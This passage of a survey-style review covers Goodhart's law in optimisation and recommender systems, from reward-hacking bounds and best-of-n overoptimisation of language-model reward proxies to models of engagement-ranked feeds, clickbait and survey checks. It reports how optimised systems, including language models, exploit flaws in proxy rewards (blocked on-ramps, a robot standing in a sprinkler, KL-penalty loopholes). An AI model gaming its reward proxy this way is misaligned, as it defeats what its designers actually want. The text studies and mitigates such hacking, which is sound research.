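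Designers usually adopt a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the situations they have in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this in *Correlated Proxies*, where a proxy must correlate with true reward across the situations and actions that an existing system, the base policy, produces. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy achieves.

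One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. When the autonomous cars drive much like people, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained them to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

If the system stays close enough to the base policy, the correlation limits the damage. Let r be the correlation, and let ΔP and ΔR be the gains in average proxy and average true reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the mix of situations and actions has changed. For each combination of situation and action, divide its new frequency by its old one and subtract 1, then average the results using the new frequencies. The guarantee is

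ΔR ≥ [ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

This follows from writing the proxy (in standard deviations from its base average) as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond what the remainder can contribute must come from true reward.

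For example, if r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.4, the remainder can account for at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the gain, so true reward has risen by at least 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If r is only 0.6, the remainder could account for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the entire gain, so we can't infer any improvement. A system with a weaker correlation therefore has to stay closer to the base policy to give the same assurance.

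The correlation is an average relation, so it can be high even if the proxy sometimes reverses the true order. It is not ordinal, because stretching the proxy's scale unevenly changes r. Estimating r requires some measurements of true reward under the base policy. If the new system produces situations that never occurred under the base policy, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on χ² in five settings. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the proxy for controlling diabetics' blood glucose prioritises saving money on insulin. In the tomato setting, a robot meant to water plants also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered to it. The table shows median true reward, and higher is better.

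| Setting | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy optimised with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Optimisation without the penalty did worse than the base policy in every setting, and optimisation with the penalty did better. But the figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, and the researchers needed the true reward to identify which was best. In the language-model setting, the "true reward" was a larger reward model's score, which is itself a proxy.

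The penalty's success also depends on which differences it covers. In the glucose and pandemic settings, penalising only differences from the base policy's actions at each moment brought no real improvement over that policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time acts almost identically to the base policy but leads to very different glucose levels. A penalty that takes account of the situations the actions lead to worked better. A recommender could have the same problem if it makes each suggestion only a little more sensational than before and the small changes add up over months.

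Language-model developers usually penalise a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old frequencies. Kwa and colleagues prove that this gives little protection when the error is heavy-tailed. If a system raises the probability of outcomes above a very high proxy level t to c/t, for any fixed positive number c, the average proxy rises by about c or more, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. The system could therefore reach any average proxy score, however high, with no gain in utility and almost no departure from its base behaviour by this measure. Limiting the chi-squared divergence prevents this if the proxy has a finite standard deviation, because the average proxy can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations.

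### Stopping at the turning point

Another remedy is to optimise only until true preference stops rising. Khalaf and his co-authors study this for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n optimises the proxy harder. If u is an answer's percentile by proxy score among all possible answers, from 0 to 1, then the winner's percentile has density n·u^(n−1).

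Moving from n₁ candidates to a larger number n₂ multiplies the density by (n₂/n₁)u^(n₂−n₁), which rises with u. This is Milgrom's condition again, so if true preference rises with the proxy throughout, more candidates always help. Trouble begins when preference falls at the top. Suppose the true preference for an answer equals u up to the 90th percentile and is zero above it, because the highest scores go to answers that exploit flaws in the proxy. Expected preference is then

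[n/(n + 1)] × 0.9^(n+1).

It rises from 0.405 with one candidate to 0.492 with three, then falls to 0.285 with ten and 0.005 with fifty. The average proxy percentile, which is n/(n + 1) with n candidates, rises throughout.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, expected true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. This is too general. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the proxy and again between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 everywhere else. Expected true reward then rises to 0.30 at n = 3, falls to 0.03 by n = 25 and rises again to 0.70 near n = 2,560. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

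The claim does hold for best-of-n if preference rises and then falls at most once as the proxy rises. For any level c, preference minus c then changes sign at most twice, and averaging with the density n·u^(n−1) never adds sign changes. So as n grows, expected preference crosses any level at most twice, first going up and then going down, and therefore has at most one peak. A company that relies on the theorem has to assume something about how preference varies with the proxy, such as that only the very highest scores are misleading.

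To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues propose a one-time calibration, which requires both proxy and true scores for a sample of answers. They also recommend a softer form of selection, in which a higher score makes an answer more likely to win without guaranteeing it. For example, a system could weight each possible answer by e^(λu), where u is the proxy score and a larger λ means more pressure. Expected preference then changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between preference and the proxy among the answers the system currently selects. More pressure helps while this covariance is positive, and at the peak it is zero. The overall correlation in old logs could still be strongly positive at that point, because the logs include many answers that the system no longer selects.

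In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy fall as true reward rose among the highest-scoring answers. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around fifty candidates. They also trained small reward models to imitate an established one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. Where true reward rose and then fell, they found a setting at the peak. Where a proxy conflicted with true reward from the start, the best setting gave the proxy no weight.

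Neth considers a more general rule for cases where people cannot measure true utility but can tell whether it is rising or falling. They construct the best proxy they can, optimise it until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. The rule needs only ordinal information, but it can end optimisation too soon. In the example with two peaks, optimisation would stop after n = 3 and miss the much higher peak. It can also stop too late, since Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. Neth adds that the effects of optimisation may be delayed, and that utility may fall for unrelated reasons. If a viewing habit does harm only after several months, a site that monitors users' well-being may optimise well past the turning point before it detects a decline.

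## Models of feeds ranked by engagement, 2021–2024

The results on Goodhart's law take the gap between a proxy and true preference as given. Researchers have also modelled how that gap could arise in a feed ranked by engagement. Users might act on impulse, or they might choose well but never see what they would like most. Content creators might also learn to exploit the ranking.

### A user in two minds

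Kleinberg and his co-authors turned their story about the party guest and the potato chips into a model of a session on a feed. The user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a reflective side, called system 2, and true preference means system 2's utility. She sees items one at a time, and four numbers describe her situation:

- Value, v, is what an item is worth to system 2 on average while she is still interested.
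- Span, q, is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- Moreishness, p, is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
- The outside option, W, is what she could get elsewhere in the time that one item takes.

A session has two phases. Until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item gains her v − W. After that she stays only because system 1 keeps her there, for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. So

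expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 foresees all this, and if expected utility is negative she doesn't visit.

If p is zero, there is no second phase, and utility is (v − W) times session length. The user leaves as soon as the items stop being worth her time, and until then each is worth the same on average. As long as v stays fixed, session length is an affine function of utility, which is a stronger condition than a monotone relation. A company that believes its users behave this way has good reason to maximise session length.

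Now suppose v is 3, q is 0.5 and W is 1, and the company makes its content more moreish without changing anything else. In the last column, W instead varies between users and is spread evenly from 0.5 to 2.5.

| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Utility (W = 1) | Share of users who visit (W varies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 25% |

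Every item that moreishness adds to the session lowers the user's utility by 1. For a user with W = 1, sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.8, and beyond that she stops visiting. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in a case like this one, the level of moreishness that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

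Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that grabs system 1 may also please system 2. If v were 3 + p instead of 3, utility would rise from 4 to about 4.17 at p = 0.29 and then fall. But the company would still see sessions lengthen up to p = 0.85, where utility is again zero.

### When session length is good enough

When the company chooses content, it sets p, q and v together, and it can't observe any of them. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that if the most engaging content strictly differs from the best content for the user, the most engaging content is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. The second case can happen without any impulse. Suppose one short tutorial is worth 5 and covers everything the user needs (q = 0), while a padded series is worth 1.5 per episode and takes four episodes on average (q = 0.75). If W is 1, the tutorial gives a utility of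 4 from one item, and the series gives an average of 2 from four episodes.

The other main theorem covers content that resembles salad more than chips. Suppose that p is never above some small α, and that v is always within β of some typical value v₀. Then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2β × (session length at her best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

For example, suppose q is 0.75, W is 1, and the company can show content with v = 3.1 and p = 0 or content with v = 3 and p = 0.05. The first gives a utility of 8.4 over 4 items, and the second gives 7.95 over 4.05 items. The company picks the second, and the user loses 0.45, or about 5%. With α = 0.05, β = 0.05 and v₀ = 3.05, the theorem bounds the loss at 0.56. The guarantee weakens as sessions get longer, because a small shortfall in value recurs with every item.

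To find out which kind of content it has, a company could survey people after their sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if span exceeds moreishness and v is more than twice W, longer sessions are better for users on average, and if both inequalities are reversed, longer sessions are worse. However, this relation compares sessions under one design, and it can mislead a company choosing between designs. With q = 0.8, v = 3 and W = 1, longer sessions are better whether p is 0.5 or 0.6. But raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the average session from 6 items to 6.5 and lowers utility from 9 to 8.5. Surveying users in both arms of an A/B test would reveal the drop in utility.

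The share of users who visit is also informative, because system 2 decides whether to visit. In the table, this share falls at every step as utility falls. Total viewing, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest as another check, is less reliable because it rises from 2 items per user to 2.25 (three items for each of the 75% who still visit) before it falls.

The model also extends to sites that offer a choice of what to watch next. More suggestions give system 2 better options, but each thumbnail may also attract system 1. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. The number of suggestions that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although in one example it is lower.

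The model leaves out habit, which economists' models of addiction usually include. It assumes that what a user watches today doesn't change what she will enjoy or crave tomorrow. It also assumes that she can predict how much she will get out of a visit, including the part she will regret.

### Popular and niche videos

Engagement can diverge from utility even if nobody acts on impulse. Suppose a site shows a user two videos on each visit, and she picks the one she prefers or leaves. Each popular video has a 60% chance of appealing to her that day, and if she picks one, her utility is 1 higher than if she leaves. Each niche video has the same chance of appealing to its fans, who make up 5% of users and gain 10 from picking one, but never appeals to anyone else.

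| Videos shown | Click rate, fans | Click rate, others | Utility per visit, fans | Utility per visit, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 84% | 84% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One of each | 84% | 60% | 6.24 | 0.60 |
| Two niche | 84% | 0% | 8.40 | 0 |

A company that maximises clicks shows everybody two popular videos. It has no reason to identify the fans, because they click equally often whatever it shows them. Fans always click on the best video they are offered, but they get a tenth of the utility they could have had.

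The company could instead show everybody one video of each kind for five visits, then show two niche videos to anyone who had picked a niche video and two popular videos to everyone else. About 99% of fans would pick a niche video at least once in the five visits. Over 100 visits, the average user would click 82.9 times instead of 84, and average utility would be 119.8 instead of 84. If the company had known who the fans were from the start, average utility would have been 121.8. The trial loses few clicks because users who dislike the niche video can still pick the popular one beside it. It also lasts only five visits, so a company planning over a longer period would lose an even smaller share of clicks and get closer to the highest possible utility.

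Clicks during the trial show which kind of video each user prefers, but not how much a fan gains. The trial lowers every other user's utility by about 1.2 units, so over 100 visits it raises total utility only if a niche video is worth at least about 1.3 units to a fan. To know whether it is, the company needs some cardinal information from another source. The example assumes that tastes stay fixed and that a few disappointing visits don't drive anyone away.

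### Creators who compete for the ranking

So far the company has chosen from content that already exists. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators respond to the ranking. Each creator decides how much quality, x, and how many tricks, y, such as sensational wording, to put into one piece of content. In their simplest version,

user's utility = b + x − y/t,

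engagement = x + y,

creator's cost = x + gy,

where b is the utility of content made with no effort, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and g is the cost of a unit of tricks. Since g is less than 1, tricks are a cheaper way to raise engagement than quality. The site shows the user the most engaging piece among those that give her non-negative utility, and being shown is worth 1 to a creator. If tricks were impossible, engagement would equal quality and the ranking would suit users perfectly.

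Let b and t both be 1, and suppose there are two creators. Each wants as much engagement as possible for her money, so she spends on clickbait tricks first, until the user is about to leave. After that, she has to add quality with every extra trick to keep the user there. Higher-quality pieces therefore also have more tricks.

Neither creator can settle on a fixed budget. If one always spent 0.5, the other could spend slightly more and win every time. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing her plan, both choose a budget uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A creator who spends 0.7 then beats her rival 70% of the time and breaks even, as she would with any budget in that range. Calculating what the user consumes gives the following averages.

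| How the site ranks | Cost of tricks, g | Quality consumed | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| By engagement | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.27 |
| At random | any | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | any | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When recommendation is random, effort can't improve a creator's chances, so she makes none, and the user gets plain content worth 1. When the site ranks by engagement, competition pushes creators to use up the user's goodwill on tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are alike and b is positive, engagement ranking is always worse for them than random recommendation. If b is zero or negative, both methods leave users with nothing.

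The table also shows that quality falls as tricks become more expensive. A creator needs tricks to win, and nobody will spend more than 1 in total to win a prize of 1. If tricks are free, she spends only on quality. If they cost 0.5 each, she spends the first 0.5 on tricks before any quality is worth buying.

Immorlica and colleagues use this result to recommend that platforms publish their ranking formulas, which would make tricks easier and so might raise the quality of what people consume. But in the example, average quality is a poor proxy for users' utility. Making tricks easier by lowering g from 0.9 to 0 raises quality from almost nothing to 0.67, but utility falls from 0.27 to zero because the added tricks cancel all the benefit.

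Several of these results depend on users being alike. In a version of the model based on watch time, Immorlica and her co-authors find cases with two types of user where engagement ranking does better than random recommendation, and others where it does worse. With many types whose tolerance for tricks differs widely, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator then aims at a group of users too small to justify much investment.

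The paper tests for the predicted link between quality and tricks in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, using a tweet's angriness as a proxy for tricks and its number of likes as a proxy for quality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. Both correlations are weak, and because likes are a form of engagement, the result might only mean that anger attracts likes.

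A more serious limitation is that users in the model can see a piece's quality and how many tricks it contains before they consume it. Real users can't, which is why misleading titles work. The site in the model can also tell whether a piece would give the user non-negative utility, which few companies could do reliably.

### Do people come back?

If visiting is a more reflective decision than scrolling, a company might learn about utility from when people return. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, object that in the two-system model a user either visits or doesn't, and they let her rate of visits rise and fall with her experience. Each session raises the rate in two ways. Impulse gives it a large boost that fades quickly, and utility gives it a boost that lasts. The rate at time t is

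μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)],

where μ is her usual rate, the sum is over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The α's are the numbers of return visits that a session triggers through impulse (α₁) and utility (α₂), and the β's are the speeds at which the two effects fade, with β₁ greater than β₂.

Suppose β₁ is 2 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day. A moreish session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a valuable one has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4.

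| Session | Return visits triggered within a day | Triggered later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreish | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Valuable | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

Both sessions eventually lead to the same number of return visits, but at different times. A total count of return visits therefore can't distinguish them, and a count of next-day visits ranks the wrong one higher. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, enough data on when users visited and what they saw will separate the fast effect from the slow one. The company can then rank items by their contribution to the slow effect.

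The model assumes that the slow effect is utility, and the proof doesn't establish this. A habit that takes months to form would also bring people back for a long time, and Agarwal and his co-authors say they don't model long-term addiction. Conversely, a person who finds a job through a job site stops visiting even though the site served them well. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model, so the test shows that the estimation works if the assumptions hold.

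*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) had already linked visits to utility, with a visit rate that rises when recommendations are good enough and falls otherwise. It also has interest running down during long stretches of consumption, so good recommendations alone can't raise the rate indefinitely. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on Pinterest, takes retention as a goal but estimates long-term value from behaviour soon after a recommendation. For instance, it penalises a recommendation if the user opens the item for less than a second, because such users are more likely to end the session. Early behaviour is then a surrogate for later value and needs the same kind of evidence as a surrogate in a medical trial.

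### Modelling temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) try to measure the conflict directly in *Recommendation and Temptation*. They give each item two scores for each user, one for enrichment (what she really wants from it) and one for temptation (its immediate appeal). She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options always include something outside the site. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

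Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75 when she chooses.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat video | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Outside: online gambling | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Outside: studying for an exam | 9 | 5 | 6 |

If she would otherwise gamble, recommending the documentary achieves nothing, because she will gamble anyway. The science show is the best recommendation, since she will choose it and gain 6. Adding the cat video to the list reduces her gain to 1. An extra suggestion can do unlimited harm in this model, whereas in a standard model it can't hurt because the user is free to ignore it. If she would otherwise study, the best recommendation is the documentary, because she won't watch it and will study instead.

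Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment given what the user might do instead. To follow this policy, a company needs to know how enriching and how tempting items are. The paper proposes inferring both from choices and ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. In the model, a rating can be any non-decreasing function of the underlying score, but to estimate enrichment and temptation, the company must know that function well enough to recover the score from the rating. An ordinal rating isn't enough, because the policy compares averages. The company also needs to know how enriching the outside options are on average, perhaps from a survey.

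In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, or by either true score alone. A test on film ratings from the MovieLens site gave the same result, but it used simulated clicks and treated ratings as pure enrichment. Both tests were set up so that the model was true.

### In defence of revealed preference

In the two-system and creator models, nobody is ever worse off in expectation than if the site didn't exist, because users foresee the wasted hour or the clickbait and come only if the whole package is worth it. In these models, then, the decision to visit does reveal a preference, and what counts as harm is a benefit that users could have had but didn't get. Anwar and his co-authors cite scholars who call continued reliance on revealed preference "indefensible", but this argument gives it a better defence than that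 suggests.

A defender can also dispute the standard by which the two-system model judges a session. The model gives no value to items that appeal to system 1 after system 2 has had enough, although the user may be enjoying them. In the first table, moving from p = 0 to p = 0.8 adds four items and lowers utility by 4. If the enjoyment counted and came to more than 1 per item, the longer session would be better. The defender can add that a user who says the next morning that she wasted her evening should not have the final word, because she no longer has to give up the enjoyment. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled even addiction as the behaviour of people who take its future effects into account.

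The critics also rely on revealed preferences. They propose to learn about utility from whether people visit, when they return and whether they turn on break reminders, so the disagreement is about which choices to trust. On this view, a user who could delete the app or set a timer, and does neither, gives better evidence of her preferences than she would by answering a survey, which requires no sacrifice.

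The defence is strong against the claim that people would be better off if the site closed. It assumes that users predict their own behaviour well, and field studies have begun to test how far people's behaviour departs from what they say they want. It also assumes that users decide to visit the site, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people often come across its videos embedded elsewhere.

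The model gives less support to maximising engagement. A visit shows only that the site is better than the alternative. The user with W = 1 visits whether her utility is 4 or 1, so the company can't learn from her visits alone which design she prefers, and her sessions are longer with the design she likes less.

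## Checking engagement against surveys and long-term outcomes, 2019–2026

A company can compare two designs by asking users which they prefer or by tracking who keeps using the product. Researchers have used both methods to check engagement. In the survey studies, true preference means what people say they want from a feed. The long-term studies mostly measure whether people still use the product months later, which is easier to count but a less direct measure of preference.

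### Feeds that people say they want

Smitha Milli led an audit of Twitter, published in 2025, that compared the tweets the site's engagement ranking chose for each participant with the latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. The ranking amplified angry tweets and hostility towards political opponents. Participants did not prefer the political tweets it chose, even though the chronological feed does not use predictions of what users want. The audit also considered ranking by stated preference, which would have reduced the anger but might have shown people less from the other political side.

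Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build news feeds by hand. Each participant picked one of three imaginary users, such as a 21-year-old conservative, and arranged posts from a stock of 15 into an ideal feed for that person, discarding any that didn't belong. The researchers then sorted the same stock by the engagement each post had received on Facebook. The hand-made feeds overlapped with this engagement feed less than random feeds did (t = −2.819, p = 0.01), so participants tended to demote the posts that had received more engagement.

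The study doesn't show how often the two diverge in ordinary use, because the stock deliberately included untrustworthy and hyper-partisan sources and the engagement feed was not personalised. Participants also judged on behalf of an imaginary person. This reduces the pressure to give respectable answers about themselves, but what people think a young conservative ought to see may differ from what they would want to see themselves.

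Kim and colleagues also interviewed only people who had already shown a gap between their stated preferences and their behaviour. In a screening survey, participants spent a minute scrolling through eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. Anyone who engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of post one coin or none counted as having a gap, and 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks had one. This criterion was easy to meet, because a person who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them a single coin. Participants also gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more, which is stronger evidence of a gap.

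A small field study allows a similar check on watch time. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, gave 15 people a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that let them describe what they wanted to see more or less of. It also prompted one group to refine these descriptions as they scrolled, and kept adjusting their feed to match. The researchers compared the groups after ten days.

| Group | Wanted videos, share of feed | Wanted videos, share of watch time |
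|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 20.3% | 21.0% |
| Prompts and automatic adjustment | 49.3% | 58.7% |

People spent hardly more time on wanted videos than on unwanted ones without prompts, but roughly one and a half times as much with them. The relation between watch time and stated preference may therefore depend on the feed and on whether anything reminds users of what they said they wanted, though 15 people are too few to establish this.

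### Surveys are proxies too

Defenders of engagement metrics can reply that these studies only compare one proxy with another. Survey respondents may not know what they want until they see it, or may describe the person they would like to be.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can describe a feed they would like. The 400 participants each wrote a description of their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. They were then randomly assigned either to be interviewed by a chatbot, which asked about the feed's purpose and about awkward cases, or to revise the description alone with similar instructions. In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description and 23% were neutral. Preferences among those who revised alone split almost evenly. Many people's first descriptions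 had evidently left out things that mattered to them, but the 29% who preferred the feed from their first description show that a longer conversation can also make the description worse.

Barua and colleagues report that surveys inside feeds are usually too sparse and too general to model one person's preferences, and that few people use buttons such as "not interested". A company can still compare two designs by averaging the survey answers, and the averages may be usable even if the respondents are unrepresentative.

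Suppose design A satisfies 60% of users and design B satisfies 50%, and dissatisfied users are twice as likely to answer the survey. Then 43% of A's respondents say they are satisfied, against 33% of B's. Both figures are too low, but they are in the right order. Now suppose B's dissatisfied users often close the app before the survey appears, so they answer only as often as satisfied users do. B's figure rises to 50%, and B looks better than A. As with search results, comparing two options removes a distortion they share, but not one that affects only one of them.

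### Weighting several signals

Many platforms, like YouTube, combine several predicted behaviours into one score. They usually multiply each prediction by a weight and add up the results. Employees choose the weights using A/B tests, surveys and their own judgement.

The choice of weights can have large effects. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it counted each one, including the angry face, as five likes. Its staff later found that the weight on anger had led to more misinformation and toxic content. In 2018 Facebook changed its weights again, as part of a move towards "meaningful social interactions". Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, warned the company that the change was helping divisive content to spread and so encouraging publishers to produce it. According to leaked Facebook documents, European political parties felt that the change had forced them into more negative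 messages and more extreme positions.

These accounts come from publishers and parties with an interest in the ranking, and they don't measure what users preferred. They still illustrate why effort is an unreliable guide to value. Writing a comment takes more effort than clicking, but people comment on posts that annoy them as well as on posts they find worthwhile.

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, proposed a way to set weights systematically. In their model, a site ranks two posts for one user, who would value one of them more on reflection. Each kind of behaviour has three properties:

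- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to behave that way towards the better post than towards the worse one.
- Noise is the variance of the site's prediction of the behaviour, which is larger when the site has less data.
- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for producers to provoke the behaviour without improving the post.

If nobody games the ranking, the best weight for each behaviour is proportional to

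value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction.

To see why, let behaviour j have value-faithfulness fⱼ, standard deviation σⱼ and weight wⱼ. The better post leads by Σwⱼfⱼ on average, and the noise in the lead has a standard deviation of √(2Σwⱼ²σⱼ²). The better post is most likely to come first when the ratio of the average lead to this standard deviation is largest. The average lead can be written as Σ(wⱼσⱼ)(fⱼ/σⱼ), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the ratio peaks when wⱼσⱼ is proportional to fⱼ/σⱼ, which gives the formula wⱼ ∝ fⱼ/σⱼ².

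For example, suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while clicks have 0.1 for both. The formula then gives clicks three times the weight of likes, even though likes are three times as faithful.

| Weights (likes : clicks) | Chance that the better post comes first |
|---|---|
| Likes only | 76% |
| Clicks only | 76% |
| 3 : 1, by value-faithfulness | 78% |
| 1 : 3, by the formula | 84% |

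It can therefore be better to give more weight to a signal that the site predicts precisely, even if it is only weakly related to preference, than to a closely related one that the site predicts badly. The user's utility in this model is the chance that the better post comes first, so the goal is ordinal. The site still needs cardinal information to reach that goal, because it has to know how large the gap in each behaviour is.

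When producers can manipulate behaviour, the best weights for the user stay the same. Both producers put the same effort into tricks, so the order doesn't change. That effort is wasted, however, and producers as a group would prefer weights on behaviours that are hard to fake. This result depends on tricks being equally easy for both. If a tabloid could write clickbait more easily than its rival, their efforts would no longer cancel out, and the user would also have reason to prefer weights on behaviours that are hard to fake. The model also assumes that tricks don't make the post worse, whereas in the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues they directly lower the user's utility.

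Milli and colleagues tested the formula on links shared on Facebook. From a dataset of about 70 million links, they used those from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, which received about 90% of all link views that month. Since the data contain no survey answers, they assumed that a "love" reaction is worth one unit of value and that every other reaction is worth its correlation with "love". They calculated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links.

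The formula put most weight on "love" and "wow". Its top links had more total value than those chosen by Facebook's five-to-one weights or by value-faithfulness alone. This supports the theory about noise, but it can't show that users preferred the links, because the researchers derived both the weights and the value from reactions. The choice of "love" as the standard has some independent support. The formula's top links also contained less material that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false, and came from sites that experts rated more highly, although the formula used neither measure. Nobody saw the new rankings, so people gave these reactions under Facebook's existing system.

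### Taking the median

One badly distorted signal can skew a weighted sum, even if the others are accurate. The median is less sensitive to such a signal. In *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked out when the median is enough. They start from attributions, which estimate how much each feature of a user's history, such as the variety of her purchases, raises or lowers a prediction. They assume that each proxy's attribution equals the attribution for her true preference plus some contamination.

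Suppose five proxies give attributions of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 for the same feature, and the first three are uncontaminated. The median is the correct value, 0.3, but the mean is 0.52. The median is correct whenever more than half of the proxies are uncontaminated for that user and feature, however wrong the others are. If only half are uncontaminated, no method can always recover the correct value from the attributions alone. For example, if two proxies give 0.3 and two give 0.8, either pair could be the uncontaminated one.

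The theorem recovers the role of each feature in a preference only if the proxies are on a common scale. If one proxy multiplies all the features' influences by an unknown positive factor, the median still has the right sign, but we can no longer tell from it how strong a feature's influence is or which of two features matters more. A more serious limitation is that agreement among proxies is not evidence that they are clean. A misleading title might raise clicks, comments and shares together, and the median would then reproduce the error. A site needs outside evidence, such as a validated survey, to justify assuming that most of its proxies are clean.

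Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews of CDs and vinyl, using three proxies for whether a customer likes pop, rock, jazz or country. One was the customer's behaviour, measured by her next few purchases and ratings. The other two were profiles that two language models wrote from her earlier history. They compared the results with a model of whether she later gave an album in the genre at least four stars. On 1,000 test customers, using the median led to fewer errors about the direction of a feature's influence than using behaviour alone. For example, the error rate fell from 41.5% to 36.1% for rock and from 32.6% to 30.5% for country.

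The plain mean, however, beat the median in seven of the eight comparisons. That could happen if all three proxies were slightly noisy and none was badly contaminated, although the results can't establish this. The two language models were also given the same history and could share the same errors, which would leave no majority of uncontaminated proxies. The standard used for the comparisons was also weak, because the models of later ratings predicted less accurately than assuming the average rate for everybody. A stricter version of the method, which gives a direction only when the evidence rules out the opposite one, gave a direction for at most 1.4% of the attributions.

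### Predicting six months from one week

Platforms care about whether people are still active months later, but they can't wait months for the result of every A/B test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting between three days and three months. The workshop's standard example was using a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a new ranking formula will affect daily active users after six months.

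In 2019 the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors proposed the surrogate index, a tool for estimating long-term effects. A company uses records of past users to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from several early signals. It then applies the model to everyone in a new experiment and compares the average predictions for the two arms.

Suppose that, in past records, each extra active day in the first week goes with a 5 percentage point higher chance of being active after six months. A new design raises active days from 3.0 to 3.2, so the index predicts a gain of 1 point. But people with more free time are more active in the first week and also stay longer. If an extra day by itself raises the chance by only 2 points, the real gain is 0.4 points. If the new design also uses misleading titles that later drive away 1% of users without affecting their first week, the real effect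 is a loss of 0.6 points.

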